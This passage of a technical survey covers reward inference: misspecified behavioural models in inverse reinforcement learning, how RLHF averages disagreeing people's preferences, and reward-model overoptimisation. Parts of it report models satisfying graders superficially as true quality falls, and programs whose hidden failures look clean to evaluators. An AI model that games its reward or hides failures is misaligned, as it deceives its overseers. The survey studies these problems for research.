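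Finally, the researchers collected games from ten people and trained a policy to imitate them. These players tended not to allow enough for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers started with a nearly optimal behavioural model and mixed in more and more of the policy trained on the players. As the model became more like the people, the inferred position became more accurate, and there was no sign that a small remaining error could ruin the inference.

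This is encouraging, because real people's mistakes are unlikely to be exactly those that would most distort the inferred reward. But each experiment had only one unknown number, and the behavioural model in the human experiment improved steadily towards the truth. In practice, researchers may correct one bias but leave another that had been offsetting it, which could make the inferred reward less accurate.

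### Which errors the standard models tolerate

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked which errors in the model of behaviour are harmless if the learner has unlimited data. They judged the inferred reward by whether it has the same best policies as the true reward and, more strictly, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

The analysis covers three behavioural models. The first assumes that people act optimally, and the second that they are Boltzmann-rational. The third, the maximal causal entropy model, assumes that people maximise their reward plus a bonus for keeping their actions unpredictable.

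| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies unchanged | Errors that leave the whole ranking unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None (the learner cannot recover the ranking even if the model is right) |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes the best actions most often in every situation | Only a wrong β |
| Maximal causal entropy | A wrong weight on the bonus, and some others with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on the bonus |

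The Boltzmann-rational model is the most robust to mistakes in behaviour. The distracted drinker still chooses the better drink most often, so a learner that assumes this model will rank the drinks correctly, although it will underestimate the difference between them. The learner will rank actions wrongly if a bias makes a worse action the most common one, as when a procrastinator keeps putting off a task that they should start at once.

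None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong transition model, which is the learner's description of how actions change the situation. But at this stage Skalse and Abate counted even a slight difference in the best policies as a failure. They expected a nearly correct discount rate to give a nearly correct reward, and left the question for later work.

### A discount rate that is slightly wrong

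Skalse and Abate's next paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), showed that this does not hold in general. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs have a distance close to 0.5, which means that their rankings are largely unrelated.

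They proved that if the learner's discount rate differs at all from the person's, the standard models cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next. The same is true of any error in the transition model.

A small difference in the discount rate can matter a great deal. Suppose a person chooses between option A, which is worth 1 now, and option B, which brings a reward of 0.9x now and a cost of x a year later. If their discount rate is 0.9 a year, B is worth nothing to them for any x, so they always choose A and we can't infer x from their choices. But at a discount rate of 0.89, B is worth 0.01x, which is 10 if x is 1,000, and B is then better than A. Two reward functions that produce identical behaviour at one discount rate can therefore recommend opposite choices at another.

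Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with transition models by imagining a slippery floor. Someone who tries to step right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward function gives 1 for any move to the right and −1 for any move to the left. A second gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for moving diagonally right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. On the slippery floor, trying to step right earns 1 on average under both functions, so people with either reward behave identically. On a dry floor, people with the first reward would go right and people with the second would go left.

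If the learner is only slightly wrong about the floor, the same reversal is still possible, but it requires larger rewards that offset each other. Viano and colleagues have proposed an algorithm meant to reduce the effect of a wrong transition model.

### How both sets of results can be true

Hong and colleagues measured error in the inferred reward by how far its parameters were from their true values, while Skalse and Abate measured it by how the reward ranked the options. Suppose someone's utility for tea is 0.01 higher than for coffee, so they choose tea 50.25% of the time. A small error in the behavioural model could lead a learner to infer that coffee is better by 0.01. The inferred difference is then wrong by 0.02, which is tiny by Hong and colleagues' measure, but the ranking is reversed, so the error is as large as possible by Skalse and Abate's. Conversely, if a learner doubles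 every utility, the parameters may be far from their true values while the ranking is correct.

Skalse and Abate also proved, using cases like the tea drinker's, that an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can lead to a badly wrong ranking. This holds for any model in which small changes in reward cause only small changes in behaviour, such as the Boltzmann-rational model. Ruling out small rewards does not solve this, because a reward function can contain large terms that have no effect on behaviour.

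The better measure depends on how the reward will be used. Serving coffee to a person who is nearly indifferent does little harm. But Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some environments amplify small disagreements between reward functions. Without knowing the new environment, they could not put a limit on how badly a policy based on the inferred reward would perform there.

A more important difference is how much information about the reward the learner is given beforehand. Hong and colleagues assumed that the data identify a single reward. In their grid, the learner was given the values of the waypoint and the lava, so it could not infer rewards that cancelled each other out, like those in option B. Skalse and Abate allowed any reward function and point out that the data rarely identify just one. They also accept that restricting the possible rewards can remove some of their negative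 results. For example, if the learner is told that only one step in the environment carries any reward, a wrong discount rate no longer changes the best policies.

Skalse and Abate's negative results are also about the worst case, so a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to prove them. If people's real rewards are usually simple and the learner looks for simple ones, a pair that depends on a hidden penalty of 1,000 may never arise. This hope is reasonable, but it rests on an assumption about what people want. A nearly correct model of behaviour can give a nearly correct reward, provided that the learner already knows enough about the reward to rule out misleading alternatives.

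### The wrong bias

*Human Irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with many different biases and tested how well learners could infer each person's reward from their behaviour. Some learners knew the bias, while others assumed the person was rational apart from random noise. The learners that assumed noise often made much worse inferences, and sometimes they would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep their initial guess. But when the learner knew the bias, an irrational person could reveal more about their reward than a perfectly rational one.

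Suppose a driver passes a burger bar on the way to a Thai restaurant. A meal at the burger bar is worth 1 to them, but they count anything further down the road at half its value. If the Thai meal is worth 1.5, they stop for a burger, and a learner that assumes rationality wrongly infers that they prefer burgers. If the Thai meal is worth 3, they drive on. A learner that accounts for the bias can infer that the Thai meal is worth more than 2, whereas the same choice by a rational driver would show only that it is worth more than 1.

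The bias itself therefore causes less error in inferred preferences than a wrong model of it does. This is a reason to build better behavioural models, but only if researchers can identify the right bias. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour on similar tasks and found it difficult without prior knowledge.

### The wrong options

A learner can also be wrong about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) finds that some of these errors make no difference on average, while others lead the learner to believe the opposite of the truth.

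Suppose an office worker likes fresh coffee best, then instant coffee, then tea, but the coffee machine has been broken for months. If a learner's data don't record the breakdown, they show only that the worker chooses instant coffee and tea but never fresh coffee. Under a Boltzmann-rational model, the best-fit utility of fresh coffee falls without limit as the data grow. When the machine works again, the learner will predict that the worker continues to drink instant coffee. This can happen even if the behavioural model describes exactly how people choose among their available options.

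### What evaluators believe

AI developers often learn a reward from people's ratings of what a system has done. The ratings depend on what the evaluators believe happened, which may be wrong if the task is complicated. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modelling these beliefs when interpreting the ratings.

Suppose evaluators value a successful piece of programming at 1 and a failed one at 0, but can see only a log. When the log is clean, they believe there is a 90% chance of success, so they give it 0.9. If the program actually failed and hid its errors, a learner that assumes fully informed evaluators will infer that hidden failures are worth 0.9. A learner that models their beliefs will instead treat 0.9 as a mixture:

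0.9 × (value of success) + 0.1 × (value of failure) = 0.9.

If the evaluators also give 0 to logs with visible errors, the learner can work out that failure is worth 0 and success is worth 1.

The belief model can also be wrong. If the learner assumes evaluators believe a clean log means only an 80% chance of success, it infers that success is worth 1.13. This modest error does not change the ranking. But if every log looks clean, the ratings reveal only a weighted average of the values of success and failure, and even a perfect belief model cannot separate them.

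Lang and Forré analyse when this sort of ambiguity remains. They also show how a learner could do without an exact model of the evaluators' beliefs by using a broader model that covers them. They make a preliminary proposal to build this broader model from the internal representations of large AI models, which may already contain much of what people would believe about a situation.

### Carrying a reward into a new environment

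Even a correct behavioural model does not guarantee that an inferred reward will work elsewhere. Skalse and Abate (2023) showed that a reward inferred from behaviour in a single environment can guarantee the right policy if the person starts from a different place, but not if the discount rate changes or actions have different effects. This is because, as in the example of options A and B, the old behaviour does not reveal x, and the best choice in the new environment may depend on x.

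One solution is to settle such quantities by assumption. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) fixes the average reward in each situation under a chosen reference policy, so that only one reward function fits the behaviour. If the reward is estimated in the old environment and then used to find the best policy in the new one, errors in the estimate pass directly into the policy. Hao and colleagues instead solve both steps together, which removes the largest effect of one kind of estimation error. Their tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with the theory. But the method assumes that the observed person follows the behavioural model exactly, so it reduces errors from limited data rather than errors from a wrong model.

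Another solution is to observe the same person in several environments. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner watch an expert next in whichever environment should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They proved that, after an initial phase, the loss from using the inferred reward in any of the available environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. In other environments, an extra error may remain if the best policy depends on a part of the reward that none of the available environments reveals.

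They tested this with simulated experts in small random environments. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the largest loss across 1,000 new environments.

| Method | Ten uniformly diverse environments | Ten unevenly diverse environments |
|---|---|---|
| Infer a reward, choosing environments actively from the start | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Infer a reward, visiting the environments in turn | 0.03 | 0.20 |
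| Infer a reward from one environment | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Copy the behaviour from one environment | 0.15 | 0.20 |

A reward inferred from only one environment did worse than copying the expert's behaviour there. With varied environments, inferring a reward was clearly better, and choosing them carefully helped most when some were much more informative than others. In a separate test with 100 mazes, active selection did as well with 20 demonstrations as visiting the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert wandered randomly in these mazes, which showed that all the reachable squares were worth the same.

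The simulated experts in these tests followed the behavioural model exactly, but Villin and colleagues also proved a result for experts who don't. It assumes that the expert behaves in every available environment as if they had one particular reward, which is close to the true one. Up to a constant factor, the loss is then at most

error from limited data + the expert's own shortfall,

where the shortfall is how much worse the expert does than the best policy for their true reward, in the environment where this is largest. More demonstrations reduce only the first term. The inferred reward therefore transfers about as well as the expert does.

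This covers an expert who is slightly mistaken about the goal of a task, and one whose actions are more random or less random than the learner assumes. The second kind of mismatch is equivalent to multiplying the reward by a constant. In that case the bound on the shortfall grows with the square of the mismatch, so it is four times as large for a 20% error in the assumed randomness as for a 10% error.

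But the assumption excludes many ordinary biases. The short-sighted driver who values the Thai meal at 1.5 acts as if they preferred burgers on a road where the burger bar comes first, and Thai food on a road where the Thai restaurant comes first. No single reward for the two meals explains both choices, so the result does not apply. As with invariant prediction, a researcher can look for this problem by checking whether rewards inferred separately in each environment agree on the parts that both environments determine.

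## What one averaged reward predicts when people differ

Two people who want different things cause the same problem as one person with an unmodelled bias, because no single reward function explains all their choices. Developers of language models usually fit a single reward function anyway. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they show many people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a Bradley–Terry score to the pooled choices. They then train the model to give answers with high scores.

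### Two groups and two answers

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show how the score can go wrong in a population with two groups. Suppose that 30% of people favour answer A over answer B by 4 units of utility, and the other 70% favour B by 1 unit. Each person follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so people in the first group choose A 98.2% of the time and people in the second choose it 26.9% of the time. The pooled chance of choosing A is

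0.3 × 0.982 + 0.7 × 0.269 = 0.483.

The fitted gap is the log-odds, log(0.483/0.517) = −0.07, so B gets the higher score. But the average utility gap is 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 in favour of A.

| Share of people who favour A by 4 | Average gap in utility | Pooled chance of choosing A | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.5 | 0.483 | −0.07 |
| 60% | +2.0 | 0.697 | +0.83 |

In each population, the fitted score predicts the pooled votes perfectly but misstates the average utility. It also mispredicts the votes in the other population. A developer who applied the first population's score to the second would expect A to win 48.3% of the votes, but A wins 69.7%. The prediction is wrong even though nobody's tastes have changed, because the score leaves out who is voting, just as the model of drinks left out the temperature.

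B wins in the first population because strong preferences have a limited effect on votes. Even if the minority favoured A by 100 units, they could choose it at most 100% of the time. The average gap in favour of A would be 29.3, but the pooled chance of choosing A would rise only to 0.488. Aouad and colleagues proved more generally that, when options are described by normally distributed features, the fitted preferences are proportional to an average of people's preferences, weighted by the variance of each person's choices. On a pair like A and B, that variance is 0.018 for someone in the minority and 0.197 for someone in the majority, who would therefore count about 11 times as much.

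More votes would not reveal the mistake, because the pooled votes would be exactly the same if everyone favoured B by 0.07, and B would then be better on average. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

### The Borda count

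Siththaranjan and his co-authors also showed that when there are more than two options, the fitted score ranks them by Borda count, a measure used in voting. An option's Borda count is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof, and trace its main equation back to Ernst Zermelo. At the best fit, no change to a single option's score can improve the fit. This is true only if the model gets every option's overall win rate right:

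Borda count of y = average over alternatives z of σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where r is the fitted score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns a gap into a probability. The right-hand side rises with r(y), so an option with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the Borda count ranks options in the same order as average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every option. The two rankings differ when one option matters enormously to a few people. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of the students come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, although mentioning them would do more good on average.

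The proof assumes that every answer can have any score. In practice, a reward model calculates scores from features of the text, which can make its rankings worse. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that when scores are weighted sums of fixed features, the best fit can rank one answer below another even though everyone prefers the first.

### How the comparisons affect the ranking

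An option's Borda count depends on which alternatives people compare it with. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three answers and two groups of equal size.

| Answer | Utility for group 1 | Utility for group 2 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4 |

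The second answer narrowly beats the first, with 50.2% of the votes. But the first wins 57.5% of the votes against the third, while the second wins only 52.0%, so the first gains when the third appears more often. The second has the highest score if the third makes up 2% of the answers people see, but the first does if the third makes up 4%. This change would occur even with unlimited data, and the average utilities are the same in both cases.

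A developer could cause such a change by accident, since language models often give the same answer in many wordings. Extra paraphrases of the third answer would have the same effect as showing it more often. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, but someone still has to decide what counts as a close resemblance.

Shirali and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric car. They estimated the preferences of Republicans, Democrats and everyone else, then ranked the four possible replies. The reply with the highest Borda count was only the second or third choice of each group. A moderate change in how often each reply appeared in comparisons put a different reply first. They picked this question as an illustration, but report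 similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys.

Developers also cannot learn certain preferences from comparisons collected in existing ways, as *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) illustrates. The paper introduces a new dataset of people's preferences.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, tested this dependence without any human disagreement. They trained a language model to predict which of 12 possible outcomes would follow when a simulated robot pushed a cube. Then they trained it further on comparisons in which a truthful judge picked whichever of two outcomes was closer to what had happened, so an outcome that never happened could still win if it was closer than its rival. This further training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto outcomes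 that did not occur in any of the 80 simulated versions of the push.

The researchers could predict the result of training in advance from the true probabilities, the judge's rule and how they chose the candidates. They drew most candidates from the model's own predictions and ignored ties. Under these conditions, even the order of the fitted scores differed from the Borda count's order in 107 of 153 cases. A method that was given the judge's rule learned from the same comparisons without the distortion.

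### The fit as a projection

In a Bradley–Terry model, the score gap between the first and third answers must equal the gap between the first and second plus the gap between the second and third. In the example with three answers, the log-odds of the votes are −0.008 for the first against the second, 0.082 for the second against the third, and 0.302 for the first against the third. The first two add up to only about 0.07, so no set of scores can match all three.

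Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, define the scores in such cases by projection, choosing the scores whose gaps are closest to the log-odds in total squared error. Here the projection spreads the mismatch evenly over the three pairs and gives gaps of 0.068, 0.158 and 0.226. It therefore predicts that the first answer beats the second with 51.7% of the votes, but the first answer actually loses with 49.8%.

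If the Bradley–Terry model is right, the projection recovers its true scores. If the model is wrong, the projection generally differs from the maximum-likelihood fit, which matches win rates instead of log-odds. The projection does not depend on how often people compared each pair, but it does depend on which answers are on the list. Frauen and colleagues treat it as one of several reasonable summaries, along with the Borda count.

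### How much average utility is lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad the loss of average utility can be. They assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1, and that everyone is Boltzmann-rational with the same reliability β. The distortion of a method is the highest possible average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. If each person makes only one comparison, then however many people take part, no method can guarantee a distortion below

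D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

D is how much a tiny preference changes the votes per unit of utility, divided by how much the strongest possible preference changes them per unit. If β is 1, people with the strongest possible preference choose their favourite only 73% of the time, and D is 1.08. For large β, D is roughly β/2.

In the worst case, a small minority values one option at 1 and every other option at 0, while the majority values that option at 0 and each of the others at some tiny amount. If the groups are the right size, every contest is a tie, and no method can identify the option the minority cares about.

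For RLHF, Gölz and colleagues proved that the distortion is at most D², provided that nothing limits how far training can move the model towards the highest score. For large β, the distortion can be at least about β, which is twice the unavoidable amount. The two-group example fits these assumptions with β equal to 4 if the minority values A at 1 and B at 0, while the majority values A at 0 and B at 0.25. The average utility is then 0.3 for A and 0.175 for B, so the best answer, A, gives 1.71 times as much as B. D is 2.07 here, so the bound D² is 4.30.

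A method called Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a vote. It achieves the best possible guarantee, D, but it would also choose B in the two-group example, because B wins the vote.

Developers normally keep the trained model close to the original one. Gölz and colleagues showed that RLHF can then do much worse, with distortion that grows exponentially with β. In their example, nearly all the comparisons involve an answer the original model hardly ever gives. The fit concentrates on those comparisons and can misjudge the two answers the model does give.

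This result depends on the comparisons being unlike the model's usual answers. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues studied a version of RLHF that limits extreme scores. They proved that its distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible if the comparisons come from the original model. If the comparisons don't match that model, the distortion in a typical case grows only with the logarithm of the mismatch, so a hundredfold mismatch produces roughly twice the distortion of a tenfold one. They conclude that differences between users do not usually make RLHF fail.

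### In defence of the average

If the population and the comparisons stay much the same, a Bradley–Terry score can predict votes about as well as more complicated models. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested the Elo system, which updates Bradley–Terry scores after each result. They used data from seven games and from people's votes between language models. A statistical test rejected the Bradley–Terry model on all eight datasets. Yet Elo and similar systems usually predicted the next result better than models that allow for cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

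On votes comparing language models, Elo's average loss was 0.661, and that of a model with a separate win rate for every pair was 0.662. Always predicting 50% would score 0.693, so neither model predicted individual votes well. The more flexible models did better than Elo on the card game Hearthstone, where each player had thousands of recorded games. Elsewhere the data were usually sparser, and Elo's smaller estimation error made up for its wrong assumptions.

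The Borda count may also be a reasonable way to settle disagreements. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equal groups who want summaries of different lengths. One group values a long summary at 4, another values a short one at 4, and the third values neither. Everyone values a medium summary at 1. The medium summary has the highest Borda count, although its average utility is 1 and the other two average 1.33. Halpern and colleagues note that critics of the Borda count object to this preference for bland compromises. But someone who cares about fairness might prefer a summary that everyone values a little over one that two-thirds of people don't value at all.

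Average utility also has problems. In the two-group example, a utility gap of 4 means only that a person chooses A 98% of the time. They may be that consistent because they care a lot or because they read carefully. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving the most extreme preferences more influence could be dangerous. A developer may therefore have good reasons to use the Borda count, but it does not measure how much an answer benefits people.

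### How much people disagree

People often disagree about which of two answers is better. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analysed MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each pair of answers. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where each group agreed internally, the experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. These pairs were probably easier to judge, so the rate across all pairs may be higher.

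These differences largely cancelled out in the averages. The dataset compared six language models, and experts and crowdworkers ranked them in the same order. But Jha calculated that with ten models spread over the same range of scores, switching from one group to the other would change the ranking 86% of the time. A ranking can therefore hold for a different population if the options' scores are far enough apart, even when judgments on individual pairs differ.

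Some of the apparent disagreement between people comes from individuals rating inconsistently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports 44 cases in the PRISM dataset in which someone rated the same answer to the same prompt twice, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. The researchers searched for such cases, so the number does not show how common they are.

Reward models also seem to be less reliable where people disagree. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the correlation between reward models' scores and people's average ratings was 0.33 overall, and it tended to be weaker for the answers people disagreed about most.

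### Models that allow for disagreement

The simplest alternative keeps a single score but changes how developers fit it. Aouad and colleagues' "sign estimator" picks the scores that agree with the most votes, regardless of the size of the gaps between scores. It recovers the order of average utilities if people's preferences are spread symmetrically around the average. In a simulation based on real people, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8% of comparisons. It would still choose B in the two-group example, where preferences are far from symmetric.

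Siththaranjan and colleagues give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single score. They tested this on a dataset in which some people had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. A single score fitted to both kinds of judgement was higher for a harmful answer than for a safe one on 25.1% of "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a model into misbehaving. Scoring each answer near the bottom of its range reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

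A model that knows something about its users can also give them different answers. In the two-group example, giving A to the minority and B to the majority raises average utility from 0.3, the best any single answer can achieve, to 0.475. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method for doing this with groups that may overlap, using one comparison per person. They proved that, with enough data, its distortion is at most D for every group at once. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

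Asking each person more than one question also helps. If people in the two-group example judged A and B twice, independently, 34% would choose A both times, compared with 23% if everyone favoured B by 0.07. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some further conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the whole distribution of preferences.

Shirali and colleagues studied what a developer would need to learn the average utility reliably when training a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Pairs of votes from the same person allow an approximate correction. If someone from every group judges every pair of responses, a method can learn the average utility with enough data, but they proved that any such method can use only the pairs on which all the groups agree.

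Agreement between two groups is informative because it can be used to estimate their average gap. Suppose one group prefers A by a gap of 4 and another of equal size prefers B by a gap of 1. The odds that both choose A, as against both choosing B, are the product of the two groups' odds, so the log odds are 4 − 1 = 3, which is twice the average gap. But the two groups agree only 28% of the time, so the method discards most of the data.

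To use all the data, developers have to fit a separate reward model for each group, which takes more compute and storage. A developer who had learned the gaps of 4 and −1 from the 30/70 population could then correctly predict that A would win 69.7% of the votes in the 60/40 population, as long as each group's preferences had stayed the same and the developer knew the new shares.

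## Whether acting on a fitted value takes the system out of its range

Developers usually use a reward model's scores to choose answers, not just to predict votes. A model that predicts well may still lead to bad choices, because the option with the best predicted value may be much worse than predicted, as when minimising the line fitted to the parabola.

Suppose the true value of an answer x pages long is 4x − x². The value rises with length up to two pages, then falls as readers lose patience. A developer who has seen only answers of up to one page fits a straight line to their values, and the best fit is 0.17 + 3x. Its typical error on those answers is just 0.07.

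| Length in pages | Predicted value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.17 | 3 |
| 2 | 6.17 | 4 |
| 3 | 9.17 | 3 |
| 4 | 12.17 | 0 |
| 5 | 15.17 | −5 |

If answers can be up to five pages long, a developer who follows the line will choose five pages, which is the worst length available. Picking a length at random would be better, with an average value of 1.67.

### The first measurements

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect in language models based on GPT-3. Human judgements were too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its judgements of pairs of answers. They then optimised against the smaller models using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n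 sampling, which generates n answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest score.

They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model's answers and the original model's. The true reward rose at first and then fell, following

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling,
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

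where α describes the early gains and β the damage from the reward model's errors. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. For best-of-n sampling the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If the peak came at 100 answers, the formula would therefore put the return to the starting level at about five million.

Gao and his co-authors chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more data also helped. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

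### Why the true reward falls

Some of the gap between score and true reward is harmless. If the score is the true reward plus independent noise, the highest-scoring answers owe their scores partly to quality and partly to luck. When both parts are normally distributed, Gao and colleagues show that the true reward rises by a fixed fraction of the rise in score, which is one half if the parts have equal variance. The score then exaggerates the gains, but more selection still helps, so noise of this kind cannot explain why the true reward eventually fell. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data, as in the example of answer length.

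Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show in *Whether or Where?* that large errors can also undo the gains, if they are common enough. Suppose half of all answers are good, with a true reward of 1, and half are bad, with a true reward of 0. An answer that scores 10 is either a good one with an error of 9 or a bad one with an error of 10. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so the answer is almost certainly good. But if the probability of an error falls only with the fourth power of its size, an error of 9 is just 1.5 times as likely, and the answer has a 60% chance of being good. At a score of 100, that chance is 51%, barely higher than the 50% for an answer picked at random.

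With errors of the second kind, selection helps at first, but the chosen answers eventually become no better than average. They can become worse than average if the errors vary more for bad answers than for good ones, even when the errors are normally distributed.

Gui and colleagues also explain why ordinary tests of a reward model can miss the problem. The average true reward of the best of N answers is

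∫ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and Q(u) is the average true reward of answers whose score is higher than a share u of all answers. The factor N u^(N−1) puts nearly all the weight on values of u close to 1. With N = 64, the chosen answer comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time. A reward model can be accurate on the other 99% and still choose badly.

### Results from newer models

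The decline happens only in some cases. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, using a 2024 dataset with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of answers by score were no worse than average. The six exceptions were all in writing code. One of those six reward models was most accurate when choosing between two answers, and was 5.9 percentage points less accurate when choosing among 32. For three others, choosing the top-scoring of 32 answers was between 7.6 and 17.1 points worse than choosing at random.

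This is encouraging for light optimisation, but choosing among 32 answers changes a language model's behaviour much less than reinforcement learning usually does. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions. The reward was GPT-4o mini's score for each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Sonnet's scores peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's scores for the same answers kept rising, to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's scores fell by more than 21 points from their peak.

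The stronger judge's scores are only a proxy for the true quality of the answers. A constant bias in either judge could not make the curves move in opposite directions, but the stronger judge's errors might have changed as the answers changed. Yang and his co-authors also found that the trained model's answers had become more similar to one another and more formulaic, which suggests that it had learned to satisfy the criteria superficially.

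### Low average error is not enough

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that making the reward model accurate on average is not enough to guarantee a good choice of answer. The paper defines the reward model's error ε as the root-mean-square difference between its scores and the true rewards, taken over the answers that the original language model gives.

Suppose a language model gives one particular worthless answer once in 10,000 attempts. The reward model scores it 1 instead of 0, and correctly gives every other answer 0.5. Then ε is only 0.01. The highest-scoring of 100 answers is the worthless one about 1% of the time, but this rises to 63% with 10,000 answers. Further optimisation makes the worthless answer almost certain to be chosen.

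The missing condition is coverage, which compares how often the optimised model gives each answer with how often the original did. Huang and colleagues define it as

C = average of (new probability / old probability),

taken over the answers the optimised model gives. The average gap between score and true reward on those answers is then at most about √C × ε. If the optimised model gives the worthless answer 1% of the time, C is about 2, and the average gap is at most 0.014. If it always gives the worthless answer, C is 10,000 and the limit is 1, which is exactly the error it makes.

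A low ε therefore guarantees a good choice if the developer considers only policies with a small C. The chosen policy can then fall short of the best of them by at most about 2√C × ε, because the reward model may underrate the best policy and overrate the chosen one. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. Bounds on the error in an inferred reward, such as the one Hong and colleagues proved, do not measure coverage, so they are not enough to predict how well an optimised policy will do.

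### How common the misjudged cases are

Reward models also inherit mistakes from the people who judge the answers. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, describes a learner who does not know which of two reward functions is right. The two differ only in certain hard cases, where people's judgements are biased. Three quantities determine how difficult the problem is:

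- α, the share of cases that are hard;
- ε, here the size of the bias, so that a judgement favours the better option with probability 0.5 + ε under one reward function and 0.5 − ε under the other;
- γ, the average loss from acting on the wrong reward function.

After n comparisons, every learner's expected loss under at least one of the two reward functions is at least

(γ/4) × exp(−nακ),

where κ is roughly 8ε² for small biases. If ε is 0.1 and 1% of cases are hard, this is still 0.11γ after 1,000 comparisons. If 10% are hard, it is less than 0.0001γ. Rare mistakes are harder to learn about because the data contain few examples of them.

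If the learner knows which cases are hard, it can concentrate on those. Gaikwad calculates that, with the same bias, about 115 comparisons in hard cases are enough to reduce the expected loss to a tenth of γ. The learner would have to look through about 11,500 cases to find them, but could ignore the rest.

However, the calculation assumes that the data record whether each judgement favoured the truly better option, when usually they record only which option the person chose. Suppose people choose A over B 60% of the time. This fits a reward function under which A is better and people are right 60% of the time, but it fits equally well a reward function under which B is better and people are right 40% of the time. No number of comparisons can show which reward function is correct. Knowing which cases people misjudge solves this problem only if someone can also check the true quality of the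 options in those cases, for example by running a program instead of asking people whether it looks correct.

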